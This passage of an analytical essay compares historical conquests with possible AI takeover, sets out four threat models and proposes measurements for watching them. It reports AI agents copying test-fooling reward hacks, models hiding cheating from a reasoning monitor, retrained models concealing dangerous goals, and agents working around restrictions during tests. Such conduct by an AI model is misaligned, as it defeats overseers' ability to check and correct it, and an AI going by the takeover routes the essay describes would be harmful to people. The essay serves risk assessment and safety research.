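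Kokotajlo's three commanders, their comrades and their countrymen failed often, sometimes with the same weapons and against much poorer opponents. Kokotajlo, however, considered whether he had picked unusual cases and concluded that he hadn't. He wrote that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean in which they could have failed.

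Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men. Some 300 marched inland, and only four people from that march reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, an experienced conquistador who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses. He seized local chiefs, as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa, but holding one chief gave him no power over the others. He died on the Mississippi in 1542. About half his men escaped to Mexico, and the expedition founded no settlements.

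In southern Chile, the Spaniards met the Mapuche, who lived in small communities under many separate leaders, so there was no emperor to kidnap or capital to take. In 1553 a Mapuche force killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and everyone with him. Its leader, Lautaro, had worked in Valdivia's stables and knew how Spaniards and horses fought. The Mapuche soon had cavalry of their own. By 1604 they had forced the Spaniards out of all their towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 Spain accepted the river as a border. The Mapuche stayed independent until the 1880s, although smallpox and typhus had killed a large share of them.

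Albuquerque failed too. In 1513, the year Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed his plan, he attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea. His men's ladders broke under their weight, and he had to withdraw. Without Aden, the Portuguese couldn't close the older spice route through the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century it was flourishing again.

Portugal's worst failure was in Morocco, close to home. It had held fortresses on the Moroccan coast since 1415, and in 1578 King Sebastian landed with about 20,000 men to conquer the interior. Portugal could seldom raise a larger army, according to Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus. The Moroccans, who had guns and more cavalry, killed the king and about 8,000 of his soldiers and captured most of the rest. Two years later Spain took over Portugal. Spain did little better in North Africa. *Spain and the Military Revolution* describes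 its forces as stuck in isolated coastal strongholds that depended almost entirely on supplies from home.

England's East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, sending warships and several hundred soldiers to win better terms of trade. The Company could seize ships, but it couldn't hurt an empire whose revenue came from farming. The Mughals occupied its trading posts, and a fleet allied to them besieged Bombay. In 1690 the Company's envoys apologised to the emperor Aurangzeb and paid 150,000 rupees to be allowed back.

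The same company won control of Bengal in 1757, after the Mughal empire had broken into rival states. At the battle of Plassey, Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, two thirds of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar, who commanded much of the opposing army, had secretly agreed to change sides, and his troops did not fight. The Company then used Bengal's taxes to pay for an Indian army of well over 100,000 men. Its weapons had improved since 1686, but the larger change was that its opponents no longer acted together.

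The Norse tried to settle in North America about 500 years before Cortés. They built houses at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland, where archaeologists have dated Norse-cut wood to 1021. Unlike the local people, they had iron weapons. The sagas describe a party of 65 to 160 people that traded with its neighbours, fought them and went home. Greenland, the nearest Norse colony, had only a few hundred settlers, so it could hardly replace losses. The Norse don't seem to have set off any epidemic either.

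These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's main conclusion, which requires only occasional success, but they count against his explanation. De Soto had Pizarro's experience, and the Spaniards in Chile had weapons as good as those that took Mexico. Technology and experience were not always enough when the defenders had no single ruler to capture.

### When disease helped the defenders

In tropical Africa, by contrast, malaria and yellow fever killed newcomers far more often than people who had grown up there. The historian Philip Curtin collected British army records of soldiers' deaths in the early 19th century.

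| Soldiers | Deaths per 1,000 per year |
|---|---|
| British soldiers in Britain | about 15 |
| African soldiers in Sierra Leone | about 30 |
| British soldiers in Sierra Leone | about 483 |
| British soldiers on the Gold Coast | about 668 |

At the Sierra Leone death rate, a garrison of 1,000 would have about 267 men left after two years and 138 after three, even if nobody attacked it. For centuries Europeans mostly stayed in coastal forts and bought goods and enslaved people from African rulers who controlled the interior.

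Quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree, made malaria much less deadly. On a British expedition up the Niger River in 1841, fever killed more than 40 of about 150 Europeans. In 1854 William Baikie took a smaller party up the same river, gave everyone quinine daily and lost nobody. Europeans controlled roughly 10 percent of Africa in 1870 and 90 percent in 1914.

Steamships, repeating rifles and machine guns, which Europeans acquired in the same decades as quinine, also helped. The Europeans' technical lead was enormous by 1898, when an Anglo-Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 of its opponents at Omdurman in Sudan and lost fewer than 50 men. But the long delay shows that European weapons had been of limited use while the soldiers carrying them kept dying of disease.

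### Defenders who caught up

A lead in technology lasts only until the other side acquires the technology. Japan had more warning than the Aztecs. Its government allowed a few Dutch and Chinese traders into Nagasaki and learned from them that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War. The Dutch also warned that an American fleet was coming. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports, officials knew they couldn't win, and they signed a treaty the following year.

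After a brief civil war, the Meiji government that took power in 1868 sent officials to study Europe and America, hired foreign experts and built a conscript army. In 1905 the Japanese navy, whose battleships came from British shipyards, destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima. Japan had needed about 50 years to become this strong, and it got that time partly because Perry wanted trade and harbours rather than territory, and partly because the Western powers were competing with one another and had more valuable targets elsewhere.

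Ethiopia caught up with European armies by buying modern weapons. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and artillery from several European countries, and some of these weapons came from Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. When Italy invaded, Menelik brought about 100,000 soldiers, most of them with firearms, to meet about 17,000 at Adwa in March 1896. Both sides had modern rifles, so the larger army had the advantage and won. Around 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

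Catching up once didn't make Ethiopia safe for good. Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941. A defender has to keep up for as long as the other side keeps improving. Japan could do this because it learned to make its own weapons.

The Aztecs and Incas had much less time to adapt. The Aztecs put captured Spanish blades on long poles to use against horses, and planted stakes in the lake to stop Spanish boats. The Incas also learned. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But the Spaniards already held the capital, Cuzco, and he couldn't take it back.

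### Poorer peoples who beat richer ones

Wealth and general technical progress do not by themselves decide wars. Herders and hunters have sometimes beaten people with cities, universities and ironworks. The Mongols numbered perhaps a million in 1206, when Genghis Khan united them. By 1279 he and his descendants had conquered China, which had about a hundred times as many people and led the world in many technologies, including gunpowder.

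The Mongols had a narrow advantage in mounted warfare. Nearly every man could ride and shoot from childhood, each warrior took several horses, and their armies moved faster than any rival's. They relied on foreigners for skills they lacked, including large numbers of Chinese soldiers and engineers. In 1273, experts from the Middle East built the stone-throwing machines that ended a five-year siege of Xiangyang. But the Mongols' invasions of Japan, Vietnam and Java failed, where the sea or the forest made horses much less useful.

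The Comanche, who hunted bison on the southern plains of North America, acquired horses from Spanish colonies around 1700. They became better at fighting on horseback than the Spaniards and dominated the region for over a century. They probably numbered no more than about 40,000, but colonial officials gave them gifts to keep the peace, and in the 1830s and 1840s their raids reached hundreds of kilometres into Mexico. Their power depended on horses and bison. Epidemics reduced their numbers, commercial hunters destroyed the herds, and in 1874 the US army shot more than 1,000 horses it had captured from the Comanche and their allies. The last free bands surrendered the next year.

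In both cases the winners were ahead in the technology that mattered most on grassland but behind in most others, so ranking the two sides by overall knowledge would have predicted the wrong winner.

### The Chatham Islands

The Māori conquest of the Moriori in 1835 comes close to an experiment in which both sides start out the same. The Moriori descended from Polynesians who settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, around 1500. These settlers most likely came from New Zealand, and the Moriori shared recent ancestors with the Māori. A meaningful difference in innate intelligence is very unlikely to have evolved in only three centuries.

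The Chathams were too cold for the crops that Polynesians had brought, so the Moriori lived by fishing, gathering and hunting seals. Their law, which they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku, required fights to stop when someone drew blood. Mainland Māori farmed, built forts and fought frequent wars. From about 1818, northern tribes that had bought muskets from European traders killed or displaced thousands of people who had none. This imbalance ended within about 20 years as other tribes bought muskets too.

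Two displaced tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, forced a European ship to take them to the Chathams in late 1835. About 900 people arrived with guns, clubs and axes on islands where about 1,700 Moriori lived. At a Moriori council, some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders insisted on keeping Nunuku's law and offering to share the islands. The newcomers killed around 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after years of killing, forced labour and disease, only 101 were left. Their descendants still live on the islands and elsewhere in New Zealand.

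Differences in circumstances were enough for the newcomers to dominate the Moriori completely, even though the two groups didn't differ in innate ability and the Moriori were nearly twice as numerous. We can't tell from this case which circumstance mattered most, because the newcomers combined guns with experience of war and a willingness to kill. The Moriori might have done much better if they had attacked while the first shipload was still recovering from the voyage. The case does show that greater numbers give little protection to people who won't fight or who take too long to decide.

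### Which conditions went with success

Local allies best distinguish the successes from the failures in the table below. Every attacker that conquered a large state had many allies or recruits from the region. But local allies also fought for Spain in Chile and for Italy at Adwa, and both lost. Attackers didn't always need allies against a small society, since Māori conquered the Moriori without them. Disease and better technology predict success less well, because Spain had both in Chile and still lost.

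These cases aren't a random sample, so the share of attackers who won means little. A modest lead was rarely enough to defeat a united opponent that had time to learn, but it was sometimes enough when the opponent was divided. A party with a lead doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else if it can recruit some of its opponents against the others, and people have often misjudged what an unfamiliar partner would do after winning.

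| Attacker and place | Disease favoured | Attacker's local allies | Attacker's supply | Defenders' time to adapt | Attacker's technical lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in Mexico, 1519–21 | attacker | very many | allies' food, ships from the Caribbean | two years | large | conquest |
| Spain in Peru, 1532–72 | attacker | many | ships from Panama | little at first | large | conquest, after 40 years |
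| Spain in southern Chile, 1550–1641 | attacker | some | adequate | decades | large at first | failure |
| Portugal in Indian Ocean ports, 1507–15 | neither | some | fleets from Lisbon | little | large at sea, small on land | ports only |
| Portugal at Aden, 1513 | neither | few | ships only | little | small on land | failure |
| Portugal in Morocco, 1578 | neither | few | short route, poor inland | over a century | little or none | failure |
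| Norse in North America, about 1000 | neither | none | very poor | little | iron weapons | failure |
| English company against the Mughals, 1686–90 | neither | few | ships only | decades | at sea only | failure |
| English company in Bengal, 1757 | neither | many | good | decades | moderate | conquest |
| Europeans in tropical Africa, before 1850 | defenders | some | poor inland | centuries | moderate | mostly coastal forts |
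| Europeans in tropical Africa, after 1880 | defenders, but much less | many | steamships, railways | little | very large | conquest |
| Western powers in Japan, 1853–1905 | neither | few | good | about 50 years | large at first | unequal treaties, no conquest |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1896 | neither | some | poor | decades | small | failure |
| Mongols in China, 1211–79 | neither | many | herds and captured land | decades | cavalry only | conquest |
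| Comanche in Texas and northern Mexico, 1750–1850 | neither | some | horses and bison | decades | mounted warfare | dominance without conquest |
| Māori in the Chatham Islands, 1835 | attacker, mostly afterwards | none | one ship, then local food | almost none | muskets | conquest |

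## Which of these conditions hold for AI

The past cases suggest that seven conditions shaped the outcome, regardless of which side was more intelligent. Link 3, the inference from animals and human societies to AI, is fairly strong if these conditions mostly favour AI. If they mostly favour humans, even a much smarter AI might fail to gain control for as long as those conditions last.

AI's cognitive advantage is very uneven in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff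 judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Horizons also look much shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the best models of September 2026 would complete 26.7-hour METR-style tasks 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Real requests are often vague, and some may be impossible for anyone, so the internal figures could understate what the models can do.

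AI in 2026 is therefore more like the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean than like humans among gorillas. The Portuguese were far ahead at sea but had no such lead on land. A narrow lead can still bring a lot of power if it is in an area that much else depends on, and AI's lead is in software, which runs banks, factories and power grids.

### Numbers and copying

Small founding groups of animals and people often died out through bad luck. This risk is small for AI, because a developer can start thousands of copies of a trained model within minutes and restore them all from one saved file. The copies need chips to run on, which people own. Still, this condition clearly favours AI, because no animal population or army has ever been able to grow so fast.

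Copies of an AI also share its weaknesses. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The rules forbade writing code just to fool the test. Seven percent of agents working alone did so anyway, compared with 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw one of those cheats, 59 also cheated.

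Many agents can therefore fail together, so relying on AI systems to police one another is risky. But honest agents helped when they spoke up. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning about the faulty test, and only 2 after two warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so not every model has this weakness.

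### One-sided vulnerability

Smallpox helped the Spaniards in Mexico because most of them were immune. AI is immune to every biological disease, so an engineered virus could kill people without harming AI directly. But the virus would harm AI indirectly by killing the people who run its power supply.

People also depend on computers, which AI is becoming very good at breaking into. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

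A real company would be harder to attack than the test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit the public version. Defenders can use similar models to find their own weak points first, so attackers needn't remain the only ones to benefit. For now, the models probably help attackers more, because an attacker needs to find only one gap while a defender has to close all of them.

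AI has its own severe weakness, because it stops when someone cuts the power. Humans and AI each have a vulnerability the other lacks, and the outcome of a conflict would depend on who struck first.

### Overlap in needed resources

AI doesn't need food, clean air or farmland, so it shares far fewer needs with people than human societies share with each other. AI and people compete mainly for electricity, chips, and the land and water that data centres use. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world total. It expected them to use 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. In Ireland, data centres used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024.

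People are starting to notice the competition in shop prices. The research firm IDC says AI takes about half of the available capacity for making memory chips, and it expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026).

In coexistence theory, a weaker species can survive beside a much stronger one if their needs overlap little, so this condition currently favours humans. But AI's needs are growing fast, and a smarter AI could find new uses for things people need, as farmers did with the prairie. The companies bidding against phone makers are also run by people and serve human customers, so the figures measure demand from AI's owners and are little guide to what an independent AI would take.

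### Allies and divisions

The conquerors of Mexico and Bengal won by recruiting some of their opponents against the rest. People today are at least as divided, and rivalry between companies and countries already limits what they tell one another about AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this confidential information could speed up other AI developers.

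Grace left open whether people would limit AI's power by granting it few permissions. Many people now grant permissions freely because it is convenient. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that the company opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. A user can disconnect an account at any time, which protects that person from one misbehaving agent but would do little if many agents misbehaved at once.

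AI systems may be divided too. Rival companies train them to follow different instructions, and Claude's refusal to copy its teammates' cheating suggests that some would report others. Human divisions help AI only if AI systems cooperate better than people do, or if one of them is much more capable than the rest.

### Shared knowledge

Burke and Wills starved because they lacked knowledge that their neighbours had. An AI is trained on much of what people have written, and developers can copy whatever one version learns into the next. No human society has started with so much of its rival's knowledge, so this condition favours AI.

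The advantage is smaller for knowledge that nobody writes down. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Grace adds that AI's competitors are people with AI tools, who improve whenever the tools do. An AI artist would have worked much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than a human artist with image-generating software in 2022. People can keep up this way only if they can get tools about as good as the AI they are worried about.

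### Dependence

A stronger party has a reason to keep a weaker one alive if it needs something only the weaker one can supply. As of late 2026, AI depends on people for almost everything physical. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and people mine the materials and repair the power lines.

Robots can't yet replace these people. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) found that the best general-purpose model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at simulated tasks. Specialised systems do better. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a humanoid that picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. But a repair with 20 steps, each with a 96 percent chance of success, would work only 44 percent of the time if the robot couldn't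 correct its mistakes.

AI also still needs people for research, though less. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the code. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

Of the seven conditions, this one favours humans most. An AI that eliminated people in 2026 would soon run out of electricity and working machines. But this dependence protects people only to the extent that they are willing to stop supporting AI, and as hospitals and banks come to rely on AI, doing so will hurt people too.

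### Time to adapt

Japan had about 50 years to adapt between Perry's arrival and its victory over Russia, while the Aztecs had two. METR finds that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The doubling time seems reliable, since it changed by less than 10 percent when ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the method in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. However, one plausible error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

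AI abilities can grow with little warning, as they have in cybersecurity. In April 2026, a model completed the AI Security Institute's test on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By November, two models could take over the institute's hardest test network, which had taken five months to build. Attackers may soon be able to run models with similar abilities, with no one supervising their use. In 2025, the models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and the institute has since found a smaller gap.

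Progress may speed up further because AI helps with AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times and says that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. At the present pace, though, laws and institutions that take years to change will struggle to keep up, which favours AI.

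### Four ways AI could gain control

Threat models are specific accounts of how harm would come about, and they need different conditions.

| Condition | Favours, in late 2026 | Sudden takeover | Through a human faction | Through the economy | As a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast copying | AI | needed | helps | needed | helps |
| One-sided vulnerability | unclear | needed | helps | not needed | not needed |
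| High resource overlap | humans, but less each year | not needed | not needed | helps | needed |
| Divided humans | AI | helps | needed | needed | helps |
| Access to shared knowledge | AI | needed | needed | needed | helps |
| AI can do without people | humans | needed | not needed | needed | needed |
| Little time to adapt | AI | needed | helps | not needed | not needed |

**Sudden takeover by one system.** One AI gets far ahead, breaks into critical systems and takes control before anyone can respond. The closest past case is Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa at Cajamarca, where a tiny force with a large advantage seized the centre of an empire in an afternoon. But Pizarro's men could live on local food indefinitely, while an AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running. It could threaten or pay people to run them, as the Spaniards made the Incas work, but this would leave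 it vulnerable to strikes and sabotage.

The world also has no single ruler whose capture would give an AI control, so the AI would have to take over many systems at about the same time. Winning 12 times out of 12 is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. At that rate, the chance of taking over 20 similar networks without one failure is below 1 percent. An attacker could survive a few failures if nobody noticed them, so the risk depends heavily on how well people monitor their networks. As of late 2026, this kind of takeover looks unlikely, mainly because AI can't yet do without people.

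**An AI could take control through a human faction.** In this scenario, a government, company or political movement uses an AI to defeat its rivals, and the AI ends up in control. Similarly, the Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés for their own reasons and misjudged what the Spanish would do after winning. This scenario requires the fewest changes from conditions in late 2026, because the faction supplies the electricity, money and legal standing that AI lacks.

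The comparison fails in two ways. First, the faction would own the machines, so it could inspect the AI and try to change its goals by retraining it, which the Tlaxcalans couldn't do with Cortés. This should make the faction safer than Tlaxcala was, but might also make the faction overconfident. Second, Cortés needed tens of thousands of allied warriors, many of whom went home when he was losing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A faction whose AI could do that work would need far fewer supporters than any past conqueror.

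An AI might also follow its owners' orders throughout. Most people would still lose power in that case, but to other people, so their loss would not show whether AI had come to dominate humans.

**Gradual displacement through the economy.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without them. Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and listen to them.

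If AI can do the same work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't. Workers then lose their wages, and governments come to rely on taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. If governments respond by paying everyone an income, people will depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

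This could happen even while people get richer. Suppose AI-run businesses that serve one another make up 1 percent of the economy and grow by 20 percent a year, while the rest grows by 2 percent. After about 28 years they make up half of the economy, although the rest has grown by about 75 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

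In the closest past case, tractors and trucks replaced horses, though nobody intended an attack on horses. Unlike horses, people have votes and property, and they could tax AI companies, require human approval for important decisions or limit what AI may own. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, which suggests that such protections can last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every such rule gives up some profit, so companies and countries have a reason to evade it. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which started out strong but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

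In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in a way that led to extinction, most likely starting in the 2030s. This is one person's judgement, and it is hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people would have more time to see which protections worked. Even without a stall, a gradual loss of control would give people more time to adapt than a sudden takeover, but it would also be easier to ignore.

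**Harm from competition for land and energy.** An AI with large goals might take what people need without wanting to hurt them, just as loggers and miners take land that gorillas need. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at the rate the International Energy Agency expects up to 2030, it would match the whole world's 2024 use by about 2055. However, growth rarely continues at one rate for so long, and the world will also produce more electricity by then.

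People own the land and power lines that AI needs, so under present law a data centre's operator has to pay for them, whereas gorillas can't own a forest or charge for its trees. That protection works only while courts enforce it and people are unwilling to sell. An owner who can earn more by supplying a data centre than by supplying a town may choose the data centre. The comparison with gorillas is too hopeful in one respect, because people breathe the same air as gorillas and so have a selfish reason to keep it clean, which machines lack.

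### The weaker party builds the stronger

AI differs from every past case in a basic way, because the weaker party designs the stronger one, trains it, tests it and chooses where to use it. Gorillas never had that control over humans, and the Aztecs never had it over Cortés.

On a hopeful reading, the past is a poor guide because AI developers have much finer control over their models than people had over the animals they domesticated. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the animals whose behaviour suited them. AI developers can run a model through thousands of invented situations, compare it with earlier versions and discard it if it behaves badly. Claude's behaviour in Vaid's experiments suggests that training can produce a model that keeps to a rule when its teammates break it. Developers also have a commercial reason to build such models. Grace points out that employers often prefer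 people who reliably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and buyers of AI may share that preference.

One worry is that developers select for behaviour that scores well in training, which may not be the behaviour they want. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers rewarded models for satisfying the monitor, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but hid their intention.

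Retraining models that fail a safety test can leave a larger share of dangerous models than discarding them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models have dangerous goals, and a test catches 90 of them. If developers discard those 90, 10 of the 910 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1 percent. If they instead retrain the 90 until they pass, and half become safe while the other half learn to hide their goals, 55 of the 1,000 models that pass are dangerous, or 5.5 percent.

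Conquerors had to break through walls, but the companies that design AI connect it to their own computers and pay for its electricity. In 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents had entered real outside systems or worked around restrictions during tests. The harm seems to have been limited, and developers can learn from such incidents. But the incidents also show that developers don't always control what their AI can reach.

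Both readings can be right at different times. The designer's advantage is greatest while people understand the system, can replace it and aren't in a hurry. It shrinks as AI does more of the designing of its successors, because people then have to trust one model's description of the next. Competition shrinks it too, since a company that stops to investigate may fall behind one that doesn't. Unlike the defenders in earlier conquests, people can decide how fast their potential rival grows, if enough of them agree.

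### What to measure

Dependence and resource overlap are the most important conditions to watch, because both favour humans now and could change. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. These and several other measurements would show any change early.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Warning sign |
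|---|---|---|
| Code changes that need a person at Google DeepMind | about 88 percent, October 2026 | a steep fall, especially in decisions about what to build |
| General-purpose models controlling a simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 attempts, November 2026 | robots that reliably repair power equipment and build other robots |
| AI spending that no person approves | no reliable figure | rapid growth, especially in payments from one AI system to another |
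| Share of income that goes to workers | about 60 percent in the US | a lasting fall while the economy grows |
| Data centres' share of world electricity | about 1.5 percent in 2024 | a rising share together with higher household bills |
| AI's share of memory-chip capacity | about half, December 2026 | shortages that spread to food, land or water |

No single figure can show whether these conditions hold for AI. AI could write all of a company's code and still depend on electricians, and data centres could use far more electricity without hurting anyone if power companies built enough new supply. Prices help show whether AI's use of a resource is hurting people, because they rise when demand from people and AI exceeds supply.

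An operator could test AI's dependence on people directly by keeping all staff out of one data centre for a month. Robots and software would handle the faults, and the operator would record what failed and how long the machines kept working. Repeating this every year, and then trying it at a power station and a chip factory, would show how much AI still depends on people.
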